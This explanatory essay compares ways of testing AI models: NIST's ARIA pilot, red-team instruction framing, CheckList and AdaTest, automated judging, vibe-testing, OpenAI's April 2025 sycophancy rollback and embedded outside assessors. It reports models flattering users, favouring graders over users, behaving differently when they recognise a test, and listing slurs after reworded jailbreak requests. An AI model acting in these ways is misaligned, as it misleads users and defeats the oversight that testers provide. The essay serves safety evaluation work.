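The team's point about defining new harms may hold true for longer. A fixed test can only measure problems that somebody has already thought of. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts. They conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who uses a model and in what setting. Using software to run such a collection, even ten thousand times, will leave the same gaps.

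Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that most safety research assumes a hostile user, although it's probably worse when a model harms someone who meant no harm. The careers assistant's favoritism toward Halden Freight is a flaw of this kind. Skill at getting past safeguards wouldn't help anyone find it, because there is no safeguard to get past. It harms applicants from other companies, who see only the comments on their own letters.

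A recruiter might suspect that the assistant treats some employers differently, and software could then test her suspicion. Suppose it submits equally dull letters, one from each of 2,000 employers, and the assistant overpraises 80% of letters from one employer, Halden Freight, and 2% of letters from the others by chance. The first round will flag about 40 ordinary employers and has an 80% chance of flagging Halden Freight. The software can then submit five more letters from each flagged employer. The assistant will overpraise at least three of Halden Freight's five letters 94% of the time, but will almost never do so for an ordinary employer. The recruiter would have about a 75% chance of finding the flaw, with hardly any risk of accusing the wrong company. She only has to guess that employers might matter, but without that guess there would be no reason to vary them in the test.

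## Free probing and structured tests compared

The recruiter would combine her own guess with a fixed test. The few studies that directly compare open-ended and fixed tests of language models, together with older experiments on simpler software, give some idea of what a team gains and loses by planning its tests in advance.

### One application, three kinds of test

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot evaluation in which NIST used three methods on the same seven applications, which came from five organizations. Each application handled at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoiling the plot, planning a meal around someone's diet, or planning a trip.

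NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three methods: fixed prompts to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress-test the applications, and field testing to study regular use. Red-teamers tried to make a TV guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner suggest forbidden ingredients, and a travel planner invent places. In field testing, ordinary users chatted until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators labeled conversations from all three methods.

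NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 and published three examples.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The method that showed the most risk was different for each application. A team using only fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner almost free of risk, while one relying on ordinary users would have given the meal planner less than half the risk score it got from fixed prompts.

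The fixed tests had only five prompts for the travel planner, though, three for the TV guide and eight for the meal planner. The TV prompts were all about *Friends*, so they couldn't show how the application handled any other series. The meal prompts were requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with nut allergies and for a celiac patient, followed by a question about whether the recipe shouldn't include cheese. Whoever wrote them had already guessed what a meal planner might get wrong, which an ordinary user planning dinner has no reason to do.

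The three scores also combine different items. The fixed-prompt score is the average of annotators' answers to five questions. The other two scores include those five questions and others, and half of each score comes from the testers' questionnaires. Averaging only the five shared questions gives red-teaming 3.04, 3.74 and 3.41 for the three applications, and ordinary use 2.13, 2.88 and 2.84. By this measure, red-teaming shows the most risk for the travel planner and the TV guide, and ordinary use does not show the most risk for any application.

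The TV guide got a high risk score of 5.00 from ordinary users' questionnaires, even though the item about spoilers scored zero. The score came from users' middling marks for how helpful, complete and satisfying the application was. That is a fair complaint, since an application that withholds harmless information also breaks NIST's rules. But someone who saw only the overall score would probably assume that users had read a lot of spoilers.

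This was the only case in which testers saw more risk than the annotators did.

| Application | Red-teamers' own view | Annotators on red-teaming | Users' own view | Annotators on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 2.24 | 3.52 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| TV guide | 3.34 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 3.05 | 3.74 | 2.03 | 3.56 |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. One annotation item, about the quality of the content, scored about 7.4 for ordinary use of every application. If we count only the five shared questions, the gaps shrink, but testers still see less risk than annotators in the same five cases. This fits the evidence from the book-shopping experiment that people overlook flaws in their own conversations. In 111 of 741 answers about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators couldn't tell.

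NIST warns against comparing scores across applications because the tasks differed. The pilot is best read as three small case studies. They show that the choice of method can change the verdict on an application, but not which method is best in general. NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

### What the instructions ask for

NIST's red-teamers knew what they were supposed to break, but many others get much less guidance. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human red-teamers and 190 automated methods. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

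To measure how much the instructions matter, the researchers ran a simulation with language models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions that organizations had written for people and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. The least specific version might mention physical harm, the next might mention loss of life, and the most specific might mention loss of life through a recipe for the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 sets of instructions, and the researchers tried each attack on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

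| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named generally / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often with very general or very specific instructions than with intermediate ones, but the rise from intermediate to very specific came entirely from psychological harm. For that category, the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as instructions became more specific. For the other two kinds of harm, it fell at each step. Feffer and colleagues think the effect of specificity depends partly on how well the model is protected against the harm named in the instructions. Attacks on GLM-5.2, one of the models tested, succeeded 13.9% of the time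 when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but about 5% of the time when they were more specific.

A higher success rate doesn't make vague instructions better. An attacker told to get the model to help with any physical harm may pick an easy one, while an attacker told to get a recipe for ricin can't. A launch team worried about ricin would learn more from the second attacker, even if far fewer attacks succeed.

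The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers didn't add or remove them. Each of the five original sets either had them or didn't, and the sets differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues also used models as the attackers, and models can be very sensitive to wording. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger attacking model showed the same patterns, but a person might use an example or a definition quite differently.

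Their argument for publishing the instructions along with the results doesn't depend on these details. If the instructions were to look for physical harm and nobody reported flattery, that is hardly evidence that the model doesn't flatter.

### Lists and suggestions

Instructions can also remind people to try things they would otherwise forget. Two older experiments studied this with human testers, although on much simpler models than today's chatbots.

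*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It lists basic skills to test, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events, and provides templates that turn one sentence into hundreds by swapping words. In one experiment, 18 people with a background in language technology had two hours, including instructions, to look for failures in a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no help, six had the list, and six had both the list and the templates.

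| Help | Tests written | Skills covered | Examples per test | Problems worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 198 | 6.2 |

People given only short descriptions of what to test found two and a half times as many problems as people without them. People who also had templates produced about forty times as many examples per test but found only slightly more problems, and with six people in each group, that small gain could be chance. This agrees with the arithmetic on triggers, where a good guess about what to try could help more than extra conversations. Variety still mattered somewhat. People without templates often tested the right skill, such as negation, but missed a failure because their examples were too similar.

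The testers rated how serious their own findings were, which could have biased the results, but a new person who rated the findings afterward gave almost the same totals. A bigger limitation is that the researchers already knew the model failed in many of the areas on the list. A list of language skills helps testers find failures in those skills, but it wouldn't have led anyone to Halden Freight.

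People working from a list can still come up with their own ideas. The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial program that classified text as positive or negative. The team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, including some that the researchers hadn't considered, such as whether the program understood hashtags like "#IHateYou". The team found many bugs that hadn't come up in years of testing and customer complaints. There was no comparison group, so the team might also have found new bugs in five hours without the list.

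*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a program that suggests tests to a human tester. The tester starts with a few examples, and a language model writes many similar ones. AdaTest runs them all and shows her the ones that fail or come closest to failing. She keeps those that are fair tests, and the language model uses them to write the next batch.

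Ten experts tried AdaTest and CheckList on a text classifier and a text-completion model, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that a moderation tool would mark as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as by typing their own statements and watching the score change. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference.

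Failures per minute, like a red-teamer's success rate, can be high even when many of the failures are of the same kind. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates from the experts' results, but a tool that searches around each failure will still find more like it.

AdaTest also showed that a classifier can make few or no errors on a fixed test and still make many on other sentences of the same kind. CheckList's earlier tests had found that the commercial text classifier had an error rate of 4% on a set that included clearly positive sentences and made no errors on negated ones. People using AdaTest found many errors on both topics. For example, the classifier read "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral.

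People may rely more on suggestions as a session goes on. In a follow-up experiment, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), participants wrote more of their own tests in the first half of the session and used ready-made prompt templates more in the second. They may have been running out of ideas, or they may have learned how to use the tool.

The CheckList and AdaTest experiments mostly involved models that choose a label, where a tester can see at once whether the answer is wrong. With a chatbot, a tester might ask a question that triggers a flaw and still miss it in the reply, and neither tool would help much with that.

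### Exploring a program or following a script

Software engineers have compared free and structured testing more directly. In exploratory testing, the tester decides what to try next as she goes, while in scripted testing she writes down all the steps and their expected results before carrying them out. Three experiments used the same text editor, jEdit, to which the researchers had added faults.

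The first experiment, by Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007), found no significant difference in the number of defects each approach revealed. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) repeated the experiment without a time limit and again found no significant difference. But *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) found that people who explored detected more than four times as many defects as people who used structured tests.

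| Experiment | Testers | Defects found by exploring | Defects found with scripts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 79 students | 7.04 | 6.37 | 90 minutes each, plus about 7 hours to write scripts |
| 2013 | 51 students | 5.47 | 6.06 | 4.6 hours exploring, 19.5 hours with scripts |
| 2014 | 46 students and 24 professionals | 8.34 | 1.83 | 90 minutes each, including writing scripts |

The results probably differ mainly because the experiments counted time differently. In 2007, the students wrote their scripts before the session, so they could spend the whole 90 minutes testing. In 2014, the scripted group had to write its scripts within the 90 minutes. The results are therefore compatible. Once the scripts are written, testing with them finds about as many defects as exploration, but writing them takes so long that exploration finds far more for the same total effort.

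Itkonen and Mäntylä's replication adds some support for this. Without a time limit, people using scripts found slightly more defects than people exploring, but neither this difference nor the opposite one in 2007 was statistically significant. The people using scripts also spent an average of 14 hours writing them, not counting the time spent running them. The number of defects a student found had almost no correlation with the hours they reported exploring (0.025), compared with a correlation of 0.45 for hours running scripts. If that holds elsewhere, giving an auditor a longer free session may not help much. But the students chose their own hours, and the ones who found defects quickly may have stopped early.

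The exploring group in the 2014 experiment also found more of the complicated defects, which appear only when someone combines three or more inputs or conditions. It made 30 such detections, while the scripted group made two. This is encouraging for anyone looking for conditional flaws, but exploring testers can see how the program responds and follow up on anything odd, whereas a model with a hidden trigger may give no sign that the auditor is getting close.

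Scripts did not reduce false reports. In the 2007 study, scripted testing produced twice as many as exploratory testing, counting duplicates and reports nobody could understand as false. In the 2014 study, the scripted group filed 44 false reports and the exploratory group filed 27, a difference that could easily be chance. But the scripted group found so few real defects that 41% of its reports were false, compared with 8% for the exploratory group.

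A comparison on language models would probably be more favorable to structured tests than these experiments were. Each tester here ran a script once, by hand. A team testing a language model can have software send the same prompts to every new version, so it may get many times more use out of seven hours of writing.

### False alarms from fixed tests

Software that runs thousands of prompts also has to judge thousands of replies, and it can be wrong about most of the failures it reports. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected safety claims from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To test the claims, they used a program to turn 97 harmful requests from a public collection into 1,836 new ones, for instance by paraphrasing, deleting an adjective or replacing one ethnic group with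 another.

Three automated judges labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance by majority vote. The researchers looked for cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. The judges flagged 312 such cases. Three people then checked every one and confirmed 19, or 6%.

Of the other cases, 159 failed the check because the rewording had changed the request so much that it no longer had its original harmful purpose, so answering it wasn't a failure. Another 94 failed because the model hadn't really complied, although the automated judges had marked it as complying. Most of the rest were unclear, or the three people couldn't agree on them.

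In a sample of 150 of the rewording program's requests, 89% kept the original purpose, so the low share of confirmed cases doesn't mean the program did badly overall. Among the flagged requests, only 28% clearly kept it. When a rewording accidentally makes a harmful request harmless, a well-behaved model will answer it, and the test will count that as a failure. Rewording mistakes are therefore more common among the flagged requests than among the program's requests as a whole.

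Failures were rare, which made this worse, as it does when most of the models an auditor tests are clean. The models received about 3,400 reworded versions of requests they had refused. Even if all 293 unconfirmed flags were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be under 9%, but people confirmed a failure in only about one request in 180.

Retrying the flagged requests didn't solve the problem. Moshood and colleagues ran each one four more times, and the judges also labeled about 80% of the new replies as compliance. Repetition can show that a result is stable, but a judge that mislabels one reply is likely to mislabel similar ones. Likewise, an auditor who misreads an odd reply is likely to make the same mistake when she retries the request before reporting the result.

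The test still revealed behavior that the original requests had not revealed. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests, yet the 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that this method could check. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against Black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans in all five tries of a reworded request.

People had to read 312 flagged cases to find those 19 failures, and they agreed only moderately about which cases were real failures (a kappa of 0.56). They didn't read the replies that the judges had passed, so nobody knows how many real failures the test missed. A launch team that reported the automated count would have overstated the number of confirmed failures by a factor of 16. The confirmed failures did include a model listing slurs, which the team would have missed if it had dismissed the results as noise.

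### Finding a flaw and measuring it

Free probing and structured tests are useful for different jobs. The software experiments scored people only on finding defects, which suits exploration because one sighting is usually enough to establish a defect in a text editor. A team testing a language model also needs to know how often a flaw appears, whether it affects some users more than others, and whether the latest update made it worse. Measuring these requires consistent prompts and scoring, and usually a large sample.

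An auditor shouldn't use the same conversations to find a flaw and to measure it. Suppose a model has 50 minor quirks, each of which appears independently in 2% of conversations. In 30 conversations, any particular quirk has only about a 2% chance of appearing three or more times, but the chance that at least one of the 50 will is about two in three. The auditor will notice that one and may report that it happens in 10% of conversations, five times the true rate. Even a careful auditor can make this mistake, because she is measuring the quirk that happened to be most common in her sample. She needs new conversations to estimate its true rate.

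Fixed tests have gaps that are easy to overlook because the tests look thorough. Moshood and colleagues identified 29 claims in the companies' documents that someone could check by sending prompts, but the public collection had a suitable request for only 17 of them. A request in the same broad category as a claim, such as self-harm, didn't always test that claim. So when a tester's impression conflicts with a good test result, as happened before ChatGPT's sycophantic update in 2025, the team should check whether the test covers what the tester noticed.

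A structured exercise can leave some room for the unexpected. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes red-teaming as a tool for uncovering the unknown, although the red-teamers in NIST's pilot had set targets. Their questionnaire also included a question about whether they had produced anything harmful outside the scenario. Such a question takes almost no effort to add, and it lets people report a flaw that nobody told them to look for.

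Ordinary use provides information that attackers and fixed prompts can't. NIST expects field testing to show what content people encounter, and how often and for whom an interaction does good or harm. The meal planner did badly on prompts about celiac disease and raw meat. A launch team can't use those eight prompts to estimate how many customers would ask such questions, though someone with celiac disease would want the flaw fixed even if few did.

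Fixing a flaw can create another that the original test doesn't cover. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a text classifier that labeled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After they retrained it on examples of the mistake, it labeled those statements correctly but began to label strongly negative statements about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. They found the new flaw because they searched again after the repair instead of only rerunning the original examples.

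## What happened when deployed models were judged by feel

When a tester's impression conflicts with a good test result, a launch team has to decide which to believe. Itzhak and colleagues study one way people form such impressions, which they call vibe-testing: judging a model by talking to it, using one's own tasks and standards. Vibe-testing is a form of unstructured probing, though a vibe-tester may care more about whether a model suits her than about whether it has flaws.

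### What vibe-testers do

The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers they found through social media. Nearly all were AI experts or other technical people, so their answers are weak evidence about the general public.

| What people typically do when vibe-testing | Share |
|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 73% |
| Compare different models' answers | 65% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49% |
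| Give vague instructions on purpose | 45% |
| Use a small personal set of test prompts | 39% |
| Run the same prompt again | 39% |

About half improvise their prompts, and only 10% have a consistent set. When they judge the replies, 92% care about correctness, 59% about clarity and 20% about consistency.

These habits should work well for flaws that show in almost every reply, especially in work the tester knows well, but less well for other flaws. A tester who doesn't repeat a prompt may not learn whether an error is recurring or a one-off. None of the listed methods involves posing as a different kind of user, which is how an auditor would catch the careers assistant favoring Halden Freight.

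Of those who answered the question, 86% had used a model that felt much better or worse than its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. But impressions and benchmarks may not usually conflict, since half the respondents chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked how closely the two match. No one checked whether the impressions were right, so the survey shows that vibe-testing is common among technical users, but not how well it works.

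Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. In one, a reviewer asked two models to explain a concept to a non-technical reader in terms of cooking, then judged the answers partly on how intuitive and familiar they felt. The researchers chose concrete, varied comparisons, so we can't tell from the collection how typical any of them is.

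Two people who test the same models by feel can disagree because each words the task differently. In one study, researchers invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite benchmark coding problems as each user might phrase them. Other language models then judged the answers from that user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller open model on 3% of the original problems, 6% of neutrally reworded ones, and 77% of those rewritten in the beginner's style. But human judges agreed poorly with the automated ones on the rewritten problems, so part of this increase may reflect the automated judges' own preferences.

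### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A launch team's impressions matter more than a reviewer's because they can stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a case where they didn't, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update went through several kinds of review.

| Review | What it involves | What happened in April 2025 |
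|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced model designers talk to the model | Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | A small number of real users try the new version | They seemed to like it |

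The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI believes that the changes together reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

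People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company didn't explicitly ask its hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The update's metrics were good, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI decided to launch it because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

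OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release, and describe known limitations in its release notes.

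### What the testers' unease was worth

Hands-on testers may have caught what the tests missed, but commentators differ on how much to fault OpenAI for overruling them. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, argues that the company's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgment. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic to the decision. He estimates that such a review produces hundreds of signals, and he thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He adds that models often seem weird during development and that it can be very hard to work out why.

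The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well. The hands-on testers had another standard to apply, since they knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

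But nobody has reported that these testers named sycophancy before the launch. They probably provoked the flaw and noticed something, but failed at the third of the four steps, identifying it. "Slightly off" gave the launch team nothing specific to test. The complaints about tone may or may not have been about the flattery.

The case is also poor evidence about short conversations. OpenAI says its experts spend "significant time" with each new model, but it doesn't say how many experts tested this one, how many hours they spent or how many were uneasy.

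Those numbers matter because a large enough group will nearly always include somebody who dislikes a model. If each of ten testers independently has a 10% chance of finding a good update slightly off, about 65% of good updates will draw at least one objection. An objection would then be weak evidence of a flaw. It would be much stronger evidence if only 5% of good updates drew one. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which rate is closer to the truth.

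The team could have investigated the testers' unease without canceling the launch. It could have asked them to mark the replies that bothered them, which might have led someone to suspect flattery. To test that suspicion, the team could have shown a new person twenty pairs of replies, one from each version, without saying which was which, and asked her to pick the more flattering reply in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, there would be only about a 2% chance of her picking the new version at least 15 times.

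Lambert thinks people at leading labs can miss what ordinary users see because many of them write clever prompts or use different versions of the model. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A tester with an empty account wouldn't see those cases, and Lambert points out that a company can hardly create test users who cover everything its customers' histories might contain.

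### Why the public cases are mostly failures

The other well-known cases from this period are mostly failures too. Lambert mentions Claude 3.7, which many programmers thought was worse than the previous version because it made things up and behaved strangely. OpenAI greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

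We can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from such a list, because a case gets onto it only if outsiders learn both what the testers thought and how the model turned out. If OpenAI had withheld the April update, there would have been no backlash and no detailed account of what went wrong, so outsiders couldn't have known that the testers were right. When testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine, the company has little reason to publish that. And when a flaw surprises the public after a launch, outsiders seldom learn whether the testers had been happy with the model or had complained and been ignored.

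Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. He may be right, since, as he points out, a company may be measuring the wrong thing. But people have more reason to retell anecdotes that proved right, so the saying would sound convincing even if most anecdotes that contradict data were wrong.

A company could do better by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and checking some months later whether it was right. But OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if the testers had been happy with four of them and all four had turned out fine, that record would rule out only false-alarm rates above 53%, with 95% confidence. To learn much within a few years, a company would also need to record verdicts on small updates and on ones it never released.

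### Giving outsiders more time

A company's own testers can also see what they expect to see. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to guard against "self-confirmation." How much outsiders can find depends partly on when they get the model and how long they have it.

According to Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI said it had given outside testers both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. That doesn't tell us how many days they had for testing.

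By 2026, some outsiders had much longer to examine models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessment lasted one month, during which METR could use the companies' most capable internal models and read their raw written reasoning.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company equipment. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic has no veto. But EconoTimes'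 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what qualifies.

That power has already affected what one report could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not behavioral flaws. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that they can't check the conclusions for themselves.

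OpenAI followed in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations that will work inside it as embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI | One important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
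| METR | Look for misbehavior in a large training run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

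Apollo is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If they work full-time, that is roughly 4,000 hours. The blue team had 240 hours in the sandbagging game, and Bowman had two in the overt-saboteur game. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will accept no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

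These terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

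Longer access should help most with flaws that conversation rarely reveals. METR can search for failures across a training run, and Transluce can read many past transcripts and check whether OpenAI's tests cover the behavior they are supposed to measure. Before the April 2025 update, someone with Transluce's access might have noticed that no launch test covered sycophancy, even without finding the flaw in conversation.

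If embedded assessors find more than earlier testers did, it will be hard to say why, because they have more time and also access to earlier versions of models, internal records and raw reasoning. A company that gave outsiders four months with only a chat window might see little of the benefit. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need the right expertise, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

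### When a model recognizes a test

More testing time doesn't help if the model behaves well only during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently than it would in real use. An unusually tidy scenario or a temptation that seems too convenient, for example, can reveal the test.

Apollo lists evaluation awareness among the main limits of testing a finished model, and says its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. In another joint project, models increasingly favored what a grader seemed to want over users' requests as reinforcement learning continued. A model with that tendency has an obvious reason to detect whether it is being graded. METR raised a similar worry that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of tests might weaken Anthropic's evidence that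 the model was safe, according to a machine-written summary on the news site PulseAugur.

An audit could be much less likely to find a flaw if the model recognizes when it is being tested. An auditor might be looking for a flaw that appears in 10% of ordinary conversations but never in one that the model recognizes as a test. If she held 30 conversations and the model recognized none of them, she would have a 96% chance of seeing the flaw. If the model recognized 90% of them, her chance would fall to 26%. More conversations would help only if the model failed to recognize some of them, and a model that had learned to recognize her style might behave well in all of them.

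A model may be able to recognize casual testing, because people who are trying out a model often don't write like ordinary users. They ask about its secret goals, set it riddles and repeat the same question. Casual testing may still be harder to recognize than a fixed test suite, since real users also ramble, make typing errors and change the subject. Some of the vibe-testers' habits are probably much easier to recognize than others. A real task from the tester's own job should look like everyday use, but a deliberately vague request or a favorite test prompt might not, especially if the prompt has circulated online and was in the model's training data.

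Measuring the difference would take three sets of conversations with the same model: informal sessions by launch testers, runs of a fixed test suite, and ordinary use by people who had agreed to share it. Researchers could ask the model to guess which conversations were tests and see how often it was right about each set. They would also have to compare its behavior across the three sets, because a model can recognize a test and act the same anyway, or respond to a cue it never mentions. Raw reasoning would help, since a model may write there that it suspects a test, but an outside tester with only a chat window usually can't read it. A launch team without such figures for its own model shouldn't assume that an informal chat looks like real use to the model.

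Evaluation awareness isn't needed to explain the April 2025 update, because the users in the A/B test saw the new behavior and liked it.
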